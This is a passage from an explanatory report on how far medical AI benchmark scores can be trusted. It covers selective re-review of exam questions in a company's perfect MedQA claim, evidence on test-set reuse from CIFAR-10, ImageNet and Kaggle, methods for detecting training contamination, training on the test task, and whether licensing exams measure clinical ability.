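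The 660 questions were left from a test set of 1,273 after physicians re-annotated it, with a second review of any question that at least one of the evaluated models had missed. This removed 613 questions, or 48%, more than twice the share removed by Saab and colleagues' looser rule. Some of the discarded questions were surely faulty, but others may just have been hard, because physicians are more likely to disagree about difficult cases. Removing hard questions makes the test easier.

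The second review raises scores more directly. Suppose four models answer the same 800 questions and each gets 20 wrong, for a score of 97.5%. Some of their mistakes overlap, so together they miss 40 different questions. Physicians review those 40 and remove 30 as faulty. If each model had missed 15 of the 30, each now has five errors in 770 questions, for a score of 99.4%. If the physicians had instead removed 30 questions at random from all 800, each model would have lost about one error and its score would have barely changed.

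Removing questions raises a model's score whenever the model did worse on those questions than on the rest. A review that only a wrong answer can trigger almost guarantees this. In the example, the other 760 questions get no second review, so every model keeps its marks for matching official answers that may be wrong. The procedure also disadvantages any model tested later, because that model can lose marks for disagreeing with a wrong official answer that all four original models matched and nobody rechecked.

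Reviewing the questions that models got wrong doesn't necessarily favour Darwin over the three rivals in the announcement, because their mistakes also prompted reviews. Whether it does depends largely on whether the reviewers knew which model had given each answer. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI* repeated OpenEvidence's description of MedQA as a "fully-independent" benchmark. Outsiders wrote the questions, but OpenEvidence decided which 660 would count.

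Zero errors against two is weak evidence of a difference between Darwin and Claude Fable 5. If they were equally good, each question that only one of them got right would be like a coin toss, and two tosses come out the same way half the time. The gap between Darwin and Gemini 3.7 Flash corresponds to five tosses coming out the same way, which happens by chance about 6% of the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it corresponds to six tosses, which happens 3% of the time. The GPT-5.6 Sol result would pass the usual 5% threshold on its own, but not after a standard correction for making three comparisons.

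A perfect score also does not imply perfect accuracy. A model that makes no errors on 660 questions could plausibly have a true error rate of up to about 0.45%, or one in 220. A model with a true accuracy of 99.7% would get all 660 right about 14% of the time. If a developer tried ten versions with that accuracy and unrelated errors, at least one would probably get a perfect score.

OpenEvidence itself cautioned that the benchmarks test a model working alone, whereas doctors use such tools to support their own judgement. Darwin, the model that achieved the perfect score, was also available only as a research preview for selected partners, while a faster model called Osler was to answer most doctors' questions.

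### The independent test and the dispute over it

In August 2025, OpenEvidence had similarly claimed a score of 100% on the USMLE. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence AI scores 100% on USMLE as company launches free explanation model* reported the claim and quoted the company's founder, Daniel Nadler, who agreed that an exam score was not the best way to judge the tool in a clinic.

An outside test soon gave OpenEvidence a lower score. Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, entered 500 randomly chosen MedQA questions into OpenEvidence's website that September. OpenEvidence answered 89.6% correctly (95% confidence interval 86.6% to 92.0%). UpToDate Expert AI, a rival clinical tool, scored 88.4%, and the general-purpose GPT-5 scored 96.2%.

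Faulty questions can explain only part of OpenEvidence's 52 errors. At the rate Saab and colleagues found, about 37 of the 500 questions would be faulty. Even if OpenEvidence had been marked wrong on all of them, it would still have missed about 15 sound questions. GPT-5 made only 19 errors on the same questions, including the faulty ones.

The dispute became public in June 2026, when *Nature Medicine* published a revised version of the study. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and an apology. The company alleged that the researchers had an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying it had refused their request for access to its system for a product of their own. The researchers stood by the study and said they had disclosed their interests as the rules required.

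The company's main scientific objection was contamination. It argued, in a post quoted in Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering*, that general models have already seen common benchmark questions and their answers. The worry is reasonable, and a reviewer had raised it before publication. Contamination could have inflated the general models' lead on MedQA, though it wouldn't explain OpenEvidence's own errors. The same worry applies to the company's own result three months later, which used questions from the same public set.

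In response to the reviewers, the researchers added 100 never-public questions that doctors had asked during routine care. Twelve physicians rated the answers without knowing which system had written them. According to the *Peer Review File* (2026), Gemini averaged 3.62 on a four-point scale and OpenEvidence 3.24. These ratings suggest that contamination alone did not produce the ranking, but they don't measure how much it affected the MedQA scores.

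A more awkward problem is that the researchers queried the general models directly but the clinical tools through web pages, which may add hidden instructions or shorten answers. They explained that the clinical tools offered no direct access. The revised study also replaced the general models with newer ones and let them use search. iatroX's *OpenEvidence vs ChatGPT and the Frontier Models*, a blog post from another medical AI company, gives the published MedQA scores as 97.4% for Gemini, 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate. Gemini gained 2.8 points from the update, but the other two scores are identical to the original figures, which suggests that the clinical tools' answers dated from 2025.

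The 89.6% and 100% scores are compatible. The lower score came from a public product in 2025 on a random sample of all the questions, and the higher from a research model a year later on a set from which physicians had removed almost half the questions. A later preprint, which Spichak describes, found OpenEvidence ahead of the general models, but the company had helped design and carry out the data collection and had paid the physicians who judged the answers.

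Other companies have begun to use the independent test in their marketing. System Health, which sells a competing product, followed the study's scoring method on 500 MedQA questions, apparently the same ones, and announced 487 correct answers (97.4%), level with Gemini's published score. A company that ran the same test and scored 90% would have had little reason to publish the result.

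## The case that reusing a test set does little harm

The formulas for selection bias and adaptive overfitting describe what can go wrong when developers reuse a test set. Benjamin Recht, Rebecca Roelofs, Ludwig Schmidt, Moritz Hardt and several colleagues, most of them then at the University of California, Berkeley, looked for this harm in practice and found little. They don't dispute the mathematics, but they argue that researchers tuned models on the same public test sets for about a decade, against textbook advice, and the models with the best scores still did best on new data. In their study of Kaggle contests, they even question whether limiting reuse makes results more reliable. Nearly all of this evidence comes from image recognition and prediction contests, which differ from medical exams in important ways.

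### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

One way to check an old test set is to build a new one the same way and run existing models on it. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, did this for two image-recognition benchmarks. In CIFAR-10, models sort tiny pictures into ten classes, such as frogs and trucks, and in ImageNet they sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Researchers had used both benchmarks heavily for almost ten years. Most had tuned and tested their ImageNet models on the same 50,000 images, officially a validation set.

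The team copied the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 new pictures from the larger collection that had supplied the old ones, and two graduate students on the team did the job of the original student labellers. For ImageNet, they collected photographs uploaded to Flickr in roughly the same years as the originals. They showed these in grids of 48 to paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who picked the images in a given class. At least ten workers saw each image. The share who picked it, called its selection frequency, is a rough measure of how easy the image is to recognise. The team then chose ten images per class, 10,000 in all, with selection frequencies that matched those of the old images.

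The order of the models hardly changed on the new images, although every model did worse. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, drops that on their own look like severe overfitting.

| Benchmark | Original rank | Original accuracy | New accuracy | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16 | 95.9% | 89.7% | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | 31 | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 |
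| ImageNet | 1 | 82.9% | 72.2% | 3 |
| ImageNet | 4 | 82.5% | 72.2% | 1 |
| ImageNet | 43 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 44 |
| ImageNet | 64 | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 |

The better models also lost less accuracy on the new tests. When Recht and colleagues fitted a straight line to the results, each extra point on the old CIFAR-10 test went with 1.69 extra points on the new one. For ImageNet the slope was 1.11. Adaptive overfitting should have the opposite effect. Later models followed more rounds of tuning on the same images, so more of their score should come from fitting quirks of those images, which doesn't help on new ones. A five-point lead on the old test might then shrink to three points on the new one, a slope of 0.6. On CIFAR-10, the fitted line instead predicts new scores of about 79.4% and 87.9% for models that scored 90% and 95% on the old test, so a five-point lead grows to about 8.5 points.

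The slope is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because a harder test can produce a slope above one by itself. It should lower accuracy less for a model at 98%, which has few borderline images, than for a model at 86%, which has many. Recht and colleagues describe a simple model in which each classifier has a level of skill, each image has a level of difficulty, and the chance of a right answer depends on the difference between them, following a bell curve. If the new images are harder for every classifier by 0.45 standard deviations on that curve, a classifier with 98.4% accuracy should drop to 95.5%, and one with 85.6% to 73.0%. The measured figures were 95.5% and 73.1%.

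So the best CIFAR-10 models probably had no special resistance to new images, but they had no special weakness either. Steadily growing overfitting would have made them especially weak, so this still supports Recht and colleagues' conclusion, though less strongly than a slope of 1.69 suggests.

Recht and colleagues acknowledge that if reuse had inflated every model's score by about the same amount, neither the order nor the slope would reveal it. To detect that, someone would have had to collect a larger set of images at the start, split it at random and keep half hidden for years. The team knew of no such hidden half for either benchmark.

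### Why the new images were harder

Recht and colleagues thought the drops came mainly from slightly harder images. They could change the size of the ImageNet drop by filtering the Flickr photographs differently, even though all three resulting test sets had correct labels. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the matched set, 3.2 points lower on images that at least 70% of workers had picked, and 2.1 points higher on the ten images in each class that the largest share of workers had picked.

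This was puzzling because the matched set was supposed to be as easy as the original. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the difference to noise in the matching. They compare it to matching a pile of fair coins to a pile of trick coins that always land heads. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads every time. These appear to match the trick coins, but about half of their next flips will be tails. The Flickr candidates were on average less clear than ImageNet's images, which had already been filtered. Because of the same winner's curse that affects the choice of models, a candidate that nearly all of ten workers picked was therefore more likely than an ImageNet image with the same result to be a mediocre image that got lucky.

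Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 new workers. The original images had an average selection frequency of 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, although the new images had looked slightly easier in the first measurement. After correcting for the noise, the team estimated that it accounted for 8.1 points of an 11.7-point average drop. The other 3.6 points, give or take 1.5, could come from adaptive overfitting or from other differences between the two image sets, and there isn't enough data to distinguish these causes.

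This helps the case for reuse because it greatly reduces the drop that adaptive overfitting might explain, though not to zero. On MedQA, a 3.6-point drop would be several times the margins that separated Med-PaLM 2 from GPT-4 and Med-Gemini from Medprompt. The correction also matters for anyone who writes new medical questions to check an old score, since a fall of several points may only mean that the new questions are harder.

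### The Kaggle contests

Kaggle's contests avoid the matching problem because the organisers usually split one test set at random into a public and a private part. Contestants submit answers for the whole set without knowing which part each example belongs to, and they see only their public score until the contest ends. Any difference between the two scores should then come from chance or from fitting the public part.

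*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* covers 120 contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. It compares scores rather than changes in rank, because when hundreds of contestants have almost the same score, tiny random differences can move someone many places without any overfitting.

In the 34 contests that used plain accuracy, the average difference between public and private scores was mostly within two points, and was negative about as often as positive. The busiest contest had 35,247 submissions, and even among the top 10% the two scores stayed close. In two of the four busiest contests, the top submissions' scores shifted by about one point, and the public score was too high in only one of those two.

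Five contests had larger gaps. The organisers of one, on detecting surfaces with a robot, confirmed that its split wasn't properly random. Another had about 4,000 brain recordings, but from only seven people. In the other three, the public or private part had just 90, 100 or 209 examples. Roelofs and her co-authors treated all five as contests with design problems rather than adaptive overfitting. They also noted that the gap narrowed among the very best submissions, where overfitting should be greatest.

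A stricter check, which calculated how often a random split would produce gaps as large as those observed, gave a more mixed result. In most of the four busiest contests, large gaps were more common than expected. They were most common among the top 10% of submissions and least common among teams' first submissions, a pattern that adaptive overfitting would produce. But the calculation treats submissions as independent, which they weren't, and with hundreds of thousands of test examples even a trivial gap is statistically significant. Most likely, some contestants did overfit, usually by less than a point.

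*Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025) found that scores typically changed by 5–10% of the range of public scores when the private results came out. But this average counts changes in both directions, so it includes ordinary noise as well as any overfitting, and it covers some contests whose private part came from a later period. In one of these, teams forecast sales at Walmart, and many multiplied their forecasts by 1.02 to 1.05 because this improved their public score. Sales had risen every June for five years, but this time they didn't, and some teams in the public top 100 fell far down the rankings. They had fitted one test period too closely, though this became clear because the market changed.

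### Why there was so little damage

Similarity between models may be one reason that reusing a test set has done less harm in practice than it could in theory. Mania and colleagues compared all 2,145 possible pairs of 66 ImageNet models and measured the share of images on which both models were right or both were wrong. The average was 85%, compared with 62% for models of the same accuracy with unrelated errors. All 66 models were right on the same 27.8% of images and wrong on the same 4.7%, so about a third of the test set did not help distinguish between them.

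Similarity between models gives limited protection. Mania and colleagues calculated that it lets researchers test about four times as many models with the same guarantee, and up to 100 million models under a stronger assumption about how errors overlap. The effect on the winner's score is smaller. For models with the average accuracy of 75.6%, agreement of 85% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.59, which lowers the bias given by the selection bias formula by roughly a third.

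Very high agreement can be misleading here. Mania and colleagues also examined the 20 best designs from an automated search on CIFAR-10, which agreed on 97.6% of images. But the designs averaged 96.9% accuracy, and models that accurate would agree on 94% of images even if their errors were unrelated. The correlation between their errors is again only about 0.6. Top models on MedQA would likewise agree on most questions because they get most right.

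ImageNet's 1,000 classes may also have protected it, and Feldman and colleagues suggested that they help explain why it stayed useful for so long. MedQA has only four options per question, so it gets much less of this protection against the majority-vote attack and milder forms of it. But the number of classes can't fully explain the lack of damage, because the Kaggle study found a similar overall pattern in 40 contests scored with a measure normally used for yes/no predictions.

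Researchers' habits probably also limited the harm from reusing test sets. Recht and colleagues point out that a community that ignores every result that fails to beat the record learns less from the test set than one that studies every score. In an essay published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt writes that researchers often tried new designs on CIFAR-10, then scaled up the promising ones to ImageNet. A design that only fit the quirks of CIFAR-10's test images would have performed poorly on ImageNet, and researchers would have dropped it.

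Something similar happens in medical AI when other teams try a published prompting method on new models and different exams. But when a developer picks a particular checkpoint or prompt wording for one announcement, nobody else builds on that choice, so nobody finds out whether its score was lucky.

### How medical exams differ

A Kaggle contestant gets only one score for each submission because the answers are hidden. MedQA's answers are public, so a developer can read every question the model missed and adjust the system accordingly. Contestants in the Kaggle study had far less information than this, so the study's finding of little overfitting is weak evidence about what happens when the answers are public.

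The incentives also differ. Kaggle contestants know that hidden answers will decide the prize, so they have a strong reason to distrust their public score. In the Walmart contest, teams that relied on repeated checks within their own training data held up better on the hidden answers than teams that tried to climb the public ranking. A company that announces a MedQA result faces no second, hidden test, and the public score is what customers and journalists see.

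These medical test sets are also small. Based on the contests scored by accuracy, the Kaggle study suggests 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set, about eight times as many questions as MedQA has and 100 times as many as MMLU's medical genetics. MMLU's anatomy, college biology and medical genetics sets have 100 to 144 questions each, which makes them about as small as the test portions in three of the five contests that the study set aside.

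The standard error on MedQA falls from 0.84 points at 90% accuracy to about 0.5 at 97%, so choosing the best-scoring model can inflate its score less. But the differences between leading models have shrunk too. An error of one point, which the Kaggle study reasonably calls small, would be larger than Med-Gemini's lead over Medprompt.

### Rankings and absolute scores

In the same essay, Hardt argues that the lasting product of a benchmark is its ranking of models, because accuracy figures don't carry over even to similar datasets. He points out that popular models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet, and that ImageNet rankings carry over well to many other datasets. He also cites ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that researchers made as unlike ImageNet as possible except in size. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch,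 the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. On this view, MedQA reliably shows which of two models is better, but a 96% score doesn't mean that a model will get 96% of new questions right.

Hardt himself doubts that this stability extends to today's language models. The ImageNet models were all trained on the same images. Language models are trained on different collections of text, which their developers rarely disclose, and a weaker model may rank higher because it had more training on tasks like those in the test. Hardt proposes giving every model the same task-specific training before comparing them. He also warns that rankings which combine many tasks can be unstable, so that adding a weak model may change the order at the top. A plain average of accuracy, which papers often use to combine MMLU subjects, avoids this problem because a model's average doesn't depend on which other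 models are included.

Even on ImageNet, the order was stable only where models clearly differed. On the new images that Recht and colleagues collected, the first-place model fell to third and the fourth-place model rose to first, but their original scores were only 0.4 points apart. The top nine entries on the Vals AI leaderboard for MedQA are within half a point of each other, so a ranking that reliably separates a model scoring 96% from one scoring 80% can still be useless for choosing among them.

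In *Machine learning for medical imaging*, Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022) directly tested how often this happens in eight Kaggle contests, five on diagnosing disease and three on outlining structures in images. For each contest, they measured how much scores varied between the public and private test sets, which they call evaluation noise, and compared it with the winner's lead over the entry at the edge of the top 10%.

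The noise was greater than the winner's lead in five of the eight contests, including those on lung cancer, schizophrenia, prostate cancer and bleeding inside the skull. In a sixth, on outlining collapsed lungs, entries did worse on the private set than on the public one, and this drop was also larger than the winner's lead. The winner led by more than the noise in only two contests, on signs of COVID-19 and on outlining nerves.

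These results are compatible with the wider Kaggle study, because scores can be nearly right on average while the differences at the top are too small to mean anything. Only the lung contest is evidence of overfitting, and even there the drop might reflect a difference between the two sets of images. For someone choosing a medical system, though, the other five contests are almost as troubling, since the winner may be no better than the runners-up.

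Small medical datasets make this worse. In a Kaggle contest on predicting the genetic type of brain tumours from MRI scans, contestants had only about 310 samples. Bönisch and Losaria report that the scores were nearly indistinguishable from random guessing, with an unusually large gap between public and private results. Varoquaux and Cheplygina combined 478 studies of machine learning for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease from brain images, and found that those with more subjects tended to report lower accuracy. Selecting the best scores would produce this pattern, because chance affects scores more in small studies. The pattern would also appear if large studies included a greater variety of patients, which brings them closer to real clinical conditions.

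A ranking can also be stable and still misleading. Varoquaux and Cheplygina cite a review of 150 contests to outline structures in medical images, in which the order of the entries was sensitive to which variant of the same scoring measure the organisers used. MedQA's measure is simpler, but the answer format can have a similar effect. Command R+ came last on the Vals AI leaderboard because of formatting mistakes, and with the same prompt it would probably come last on new questions too.

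## The case that exposure during training matters more than selection

Picking the best scorer can only exploit luck, and luck is limited on a test with 1,273 questions. A model that learned the answers during training can gain much more. Suppose a model has learned the answers to a share *c* of the test questions and would get a share *p* right without that help. Learning an answer only matters on questions the model would otherwise have missed, so its score is too high by about

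$$c\,(1-p)$$

If a model would otherwise score 50% on MedQA, having learned 7% of the answers (89 questions) inflates its score by 3.5 points, about as much as picking the best of 100 equally good models. A model that would otherwise score 90% already gets most of the learned questions right, so it would have to learn 21% of the answers (267 questions) to match the 2.1 points that selection can add.

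Such exposure is plausible because language models train on vast amounts of web text, and MedQA's questions and answers are public.

### Searching the training text

The most direct test for contamination is to search the training text for the test questions. Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) did this in *MedLLM* for the web text they had collected to train a small medical model, and found no complete copies of benchmark questions. A search for shared runs of 20 words flagged 22 passages, but the matches were ordinary biomedical phrases.

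Searches for long runs of matching words miss paraphrases. A post on a study forum might describe MedQA's patient with three days of painful urination as "a man whose urine has burned since Monday", and no long run of words would match. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), a paper on AI agents outside medicine, describes a broader check of 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 benchmark items for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meanings.

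Either kind of search requires the training text, which the developers of most leading models don't release, so outsiders have to look for signs of memorization in the finished model.

### Testing the finished model for memory

In one such test, researchers give the model the name of the benchmark and the first half of a question, then prompt it to write the rest exactly. A near-perfect continuation is strong evidence that the model memorized the question, because nobody could guess a patient's age, symptoms and blood results word for word. A failure is much weaker evidence that the model never saw the question, since it may have retained the answer but not the wording.

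Nananukul and Kejriwal asked 12 models to continue 180 medical questions, with and without naming the benchmark. The continuations were no closer to the originals when the prompt named it. Only 10 of 2,160 attempts with the name came close to the exact wording, and four did without it.

In another test, researchers hide one of the wrong options and ask the model to fill it in. In an earlier study that Nananukul and Kejriwal cite, GPT-4 supplied the exact missing option for 57% of MMLU questions. This suggests exposure during training, because question writers have many wrong answers to choose from. But some options are easy to deduce. If the other three are stage I, stage II and stage IV, the fourth is probably stage III.

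Researchers can also compare the probabilities a model assigns to a benchmark's questions in their published order and in a shuffled one. If the published order is more probable, the model has probably trained on the published file. This test requires access to the model's word-by-word probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

In *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested for memorization using only the model's answers. Their benchmark, MedThink-Bench, has 500 difficult questions from ten public sets, including MedQA and the medical part of MMLU. The test assumes that a model reciting from memory will write nearly the same text each time. For each question, the team collected one answer with the model's randomness switched off and 50 with it switched on. They flagged the question if more than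 1% of the 50 were almost identical to the first answer, so a single close match was enough.

This check flagged 25.2% of the questions for Google's MedGemma-27B and 11.8% for Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. The rates for the other nine models the team could test were between zero and 7.6%. When Zhou and colleagues rescored the models on 200 unflagged questions, accuracy fell noticeably for MedGemma and Llama, but scores for the quality of the models' reasoning barely changed.

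The drop in accuracy is consistent with contamination, but a model also tends to repeat itself on easy questions, so removing the flagged questions may have left a harder set. If MedGemma was trained on a quarter of the questions, it gained little from them. It got only 38.4% right on the full set, against 69.2% for OpenAI's o3, which the team couldn't check for contamination because users can't control its randomness.

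### Reconstructing questions from their options

Nananukul and Kejriwal also tested whether models could reconstruct a question from its answer options. They first gave 14 models 3,076 questions in the normal format: the 1,273 MedQA test questions, 1,000 from Indian medical entrance exams, 500 about research abstracts and 303 from the exam-preparation site MedBullets. They then showed 12 of the models only the answer options and asked them to write the question. They excluded the questions about abstracts, which all have the same options (yes, no and maybe), so this part covered 2,576 questions. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether each attempt tested the same thing as the original.

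The two strongest models reconstructed about a quarter of the questions, and the weakest reconstructed 9.3%. All 12 models were more accurate on the questions they could reconstruct, by an average of 7.4 points (88.4% against 81.0%). The gap was 14.5 points when the models had to answer without seeing the options.

| Model | Questions reconstructed | Accuracy on those | Accuracy on the rest | Accuracy on all 2,576 |
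|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 26.8% | 94.0% | 88.0% | 89.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.9% | 93.2% | 88.6% | 89.8% |
| MedGemma 27B | 17.9% | 92.8% | 84.6% | 86.1% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 15.5% | 87.2% | 75.6% | 77.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.3% | 74.5% | 61.6% | 62.8% |

Most correct answers were to questions the model could not reconstruct. Each model correctly answered 56% to 71% of all questions without being able to reconstruct them, and both reconstructed and correctly answered another 7% to 25%.

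The last two columns show roughly how much memorisation could have added. Across the 12 models, accuracy on all the questions was 0.8 to 1.8 points higher than on those the model couldn't reconstruct. If reconstruction picked out every memorised question, contamination would have inflated these scores by less than two points. That is about the same as the selection bias from choosing among dozens of equally good models on MedQA, so this experiment doesn't show that exposure matters more than selection.

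Reconstruction probably doesn't identify memorised questions very well, though. For example, one MMLU anatomy question has the options adrenal glands, hypothalamus, pancreas and thalamus. A student who had never seen it might well guess that it asks which organ controls body temperature. Nananukul and Kejriwal had another AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, examine 120 successful reconstructions in two independent runs. In both runs, it classified 107 of them as deducible from the options and ordinary textbook knowledge, and it found none that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original. This is weaker evidence against memorisation than it sounds, because the prompt had asked for a bare question without invented patient details, and such details would have revealed memorisation.

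Another problem is that easier questions are also easier to reconstruct from their options. To allow for this, Nananukul and Kejriwal compared different models on the same question. If memory were helping, models that could reconstruct a question should have answered it correctly more often than models that couldn't. The difference almost disappeared, with the odds of a correct answer only 1.07 times as high, well within the range of chance. Most of the 7.4-point advantage therefore seems to reflect easier questions.

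The test can also miss exposure. A model might have learned from a copied exam question that certain symptoms point to chlamydia and still be unable to recreate the question from four disease names.

Questions with a wrong official answer can also help detect memorisation. All 12 models missed the same 107 of the 3,076 questions, and on 94 of these at least eight models chose the same "wrong" answer. Claude Opus 5.5 audited the 107 and judged the official answer plainly wrong for 18. None of the models can have been reciting the key on those 18. But the 107 exclude any faulty question on which even one model repeated the key's mistake, so this shows only that the models hadn't memorised the whole key. Only 12 of the 107 came from MedQA.

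### Training for the test task

A model can also gain from exposure without seeing any test questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied this with 56 language models that had not yet been tuned to work as chatbots. They split the models into those trained before and after November 2023, because developers' reports from about then begin to mention feeding models question-and-answer material during their main training. They then fitted this formula to the models' scores:

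$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

*A* is accuracy, *C* is the computing used in training, *c<sub>e</sub>* is the point at which models begin to do better than guessing, and *r* is the accuracy of guessing. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the newer models' lead over older ones that used the same amount of computing. The lead was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

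To test whether the newer models were simply better, the team gave every model the same extra training before testing it again. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks. The older models, some of which had scored no better than guessing, improved a great deal, while the newer ones improved only a little. The gap between the two groups on MMLU shrank to half a point, which was not statistically significant.

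The team also reproduced the newer models' lead artificially by giving copies of the older models a single round of the extra training. The copies then beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU. When both groups had received the full training, the difference fell to 0.6 points.

Memorised test questions can't easily explain these results, because the older models caught up after extra training that didn't teach them the answers to MMLU's test questions. The format of the questions also mattered. The team tested some benchmarks in two ways. In one, the prompt lists the options and the model answers with a letter. In the other, the prompt contains only the question, and the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation counts as its answer. Besides MMLU, the table includes ARC, which has school-level questions, and HellaSwag, which tests common sense.

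| Benchmark | Gap between newer and older models, options not listed (points) | Gap, options listed (points) | Gap, options listed, after equal training (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| ARC | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The newer models were clearly ahead only when they chose answers from a list. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that these models were better at answering multiple-choice questions but did not necessarily know more. They regard practice on such questions as legitimate, or at least unavoidable, and compare it to high-altitude training, which gave some runners an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers didn't ban it, and other athletes took it up.

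Exposure during training matters for medical AI because many developers of medical models train them on exam questions and then compare them with a model that has had less of this training. Med-PaLM 2, for example, had trained on MedQA's training questions before it narrowly outscored GPT-4. Jeong and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training both medical and general models on each task's questions, and the medical models then had only a small advantage.

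The 7-point lead may not apply to current models. The 56 models in the study all date from 2024 or earlier, and the largest had 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Developers have since made question-answering practice routine, so leading models probably differ less in how much of it they have had. However, the team found similar results for another 36 models tuned to follow instructions or chat.

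### Problems with equal training

Giving every model the same practice may make comparisons fairer, but scores can still depend on the choice of practice material. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four collections. Its score on a standard mathematics test varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection. A medical benchmark may not have any suitable practice questions, and paying doctors to write them is expensive.

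Wang and Heckel's alternative trains the model on the benchmark itself, starting with one question whose answer is known. The model then answers each remaining test question many times and is rewarded for matching its own most common answer, without using the official answers. The starting example can be essential. Without it, one small model learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses.

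The method raised the score of MedGemma 4B, a small medical model, from 69.4% to 86% on a benchmark in which models diagnose patients from hospital records. The model had received no new medical facts apart from the one worked example, so its first score had greatly understated its ability. Unequal practice can therefore make an unpractised model look worse than it is, as well as making a practised one look better.

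Wang and Heckel tested whether practising on the test questions causes the overfitting that the method is supposed to help with. They trained models on half of a mathematics test and scored them on the other half. The two sets of scores were almost the same. A bigger practical obstacle is that the method requires changing the model itself, which outsiders can't do with most leading commercial models.

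### How selection can favour exposure

Selection and exposure overlap as explanations, because developers use scores to choose their training data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that the developers of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 chose their data mixtures by extensively comparing benchmark results. A mixture can do well in such a comparison because it teaches more medicine, contains more exam-style practice, or includes the test questions, and it's impossible to tell which from the score.

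Suppose a developer trains a model on ten different mixtures and scores each version on MedQA. Each version would get 80% of new questions right. One mixture includes a student forum that discusses 5% of the test questions, and the version trained on it learns those answers. Its expected score rises by one percentage point, because it would otherwise have missed 20% of that 5%. If the versions' chance errors are unrelated, this version has about a 31% chance of getting the highest score, instead of 10%. If their errors are similar, as they usually are for related models, its chance is higher still, because chance then produces smaller differences between the versions' scores. The developer may never learn that the forum was in the data.

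Some developers select training text more directly for its resemblance to exams. Rahman and colleagues split general web text into two million passages of about 1,000 words and used a language model to measure how similar each one was to questions from three medical benchmarks. For MedQA, they used the benchmark's training questions. They kept the most similar half of the passages for each benchmark and trained their model on the selected passages. They acknowledge that their search for copied text doesn't settle whether this kind of selection could bring knowledge of the answers into the training data.

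They argue that it did not, because their model stayed close to chance on MedQA and improved mainly on PubMedQA, where each question comes with a passage containing the answer. But PubMedQA was also one of the three benchmarks they used to choose the text, so an improvement there doesn't rule out leakage. Their model also has only 0.1 billion parameters, and may have been too small to retain answers that a larger model would have learned from the same text.

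Choosing the training mixture by its results on development questions would not solve the problem, because MedQA's development and test questions come from the same three websites. A mixture that includes pages copied from those sites is likely to contain some of both. A model trained on it will tend to score best on the development questions and too high on the test questions, even if the team looks at the test score only once.

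## The case that the exam is the wrong target

A developer could avoid both selection and contamination by finalizing the model in advance, keeping the exam's questions out of its training and testing it once on an exam nobody had seen. A score of 95% would then roughly reflect how well the model answers exam questions. Critics of medical benchmarks argue that it would still be little evidence of how the model would do with patients, because answering exam questions is a different task from caring for them.

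### Exams built for people

In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) start from the premise that a licensing exam is a proxy for readiness to practise, much as a college entrance test is for success at college. Examiners have refined licensing exams over decades by observing how people perform, and researchers have checked whether doctors' USMLE scores correlate with later professional success.

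The exam works as a proxy without testing every clinical skill because a student who can diagnose a patient from a paragraph of text has normally also spent years on wards, and can take a history or notice that someone is getting worse. A language model may have the textbook knowledge without these other skills, and Alaa and colleagues see no compelling reason to assume that the exam means the same thing for a model as for a person. Even for people, a written exam may not be enough. Sun, Gibbons and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Benchmarks* that medical students in the United Kingdom must also pass a practical assessment of clinical and professional skills.

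There is some direct evidence that exam questions work differently on models than on people. Bean, Korgul and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models have Shared Weaknesses in Medical Question Answering?*, gave 16 models 874 newly collected questions from Polish licensing exams. The models did only slightly better on questions that people found easier (correlations of 0.09 to 0.13), and slightly worse on the questions that best separated strong human candidates from weak ones (−0.09 to −0.14). These correlations are weak, but the second result matters because examiners value a question largely for how well it separates candidates.

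### What an exam question leaves out

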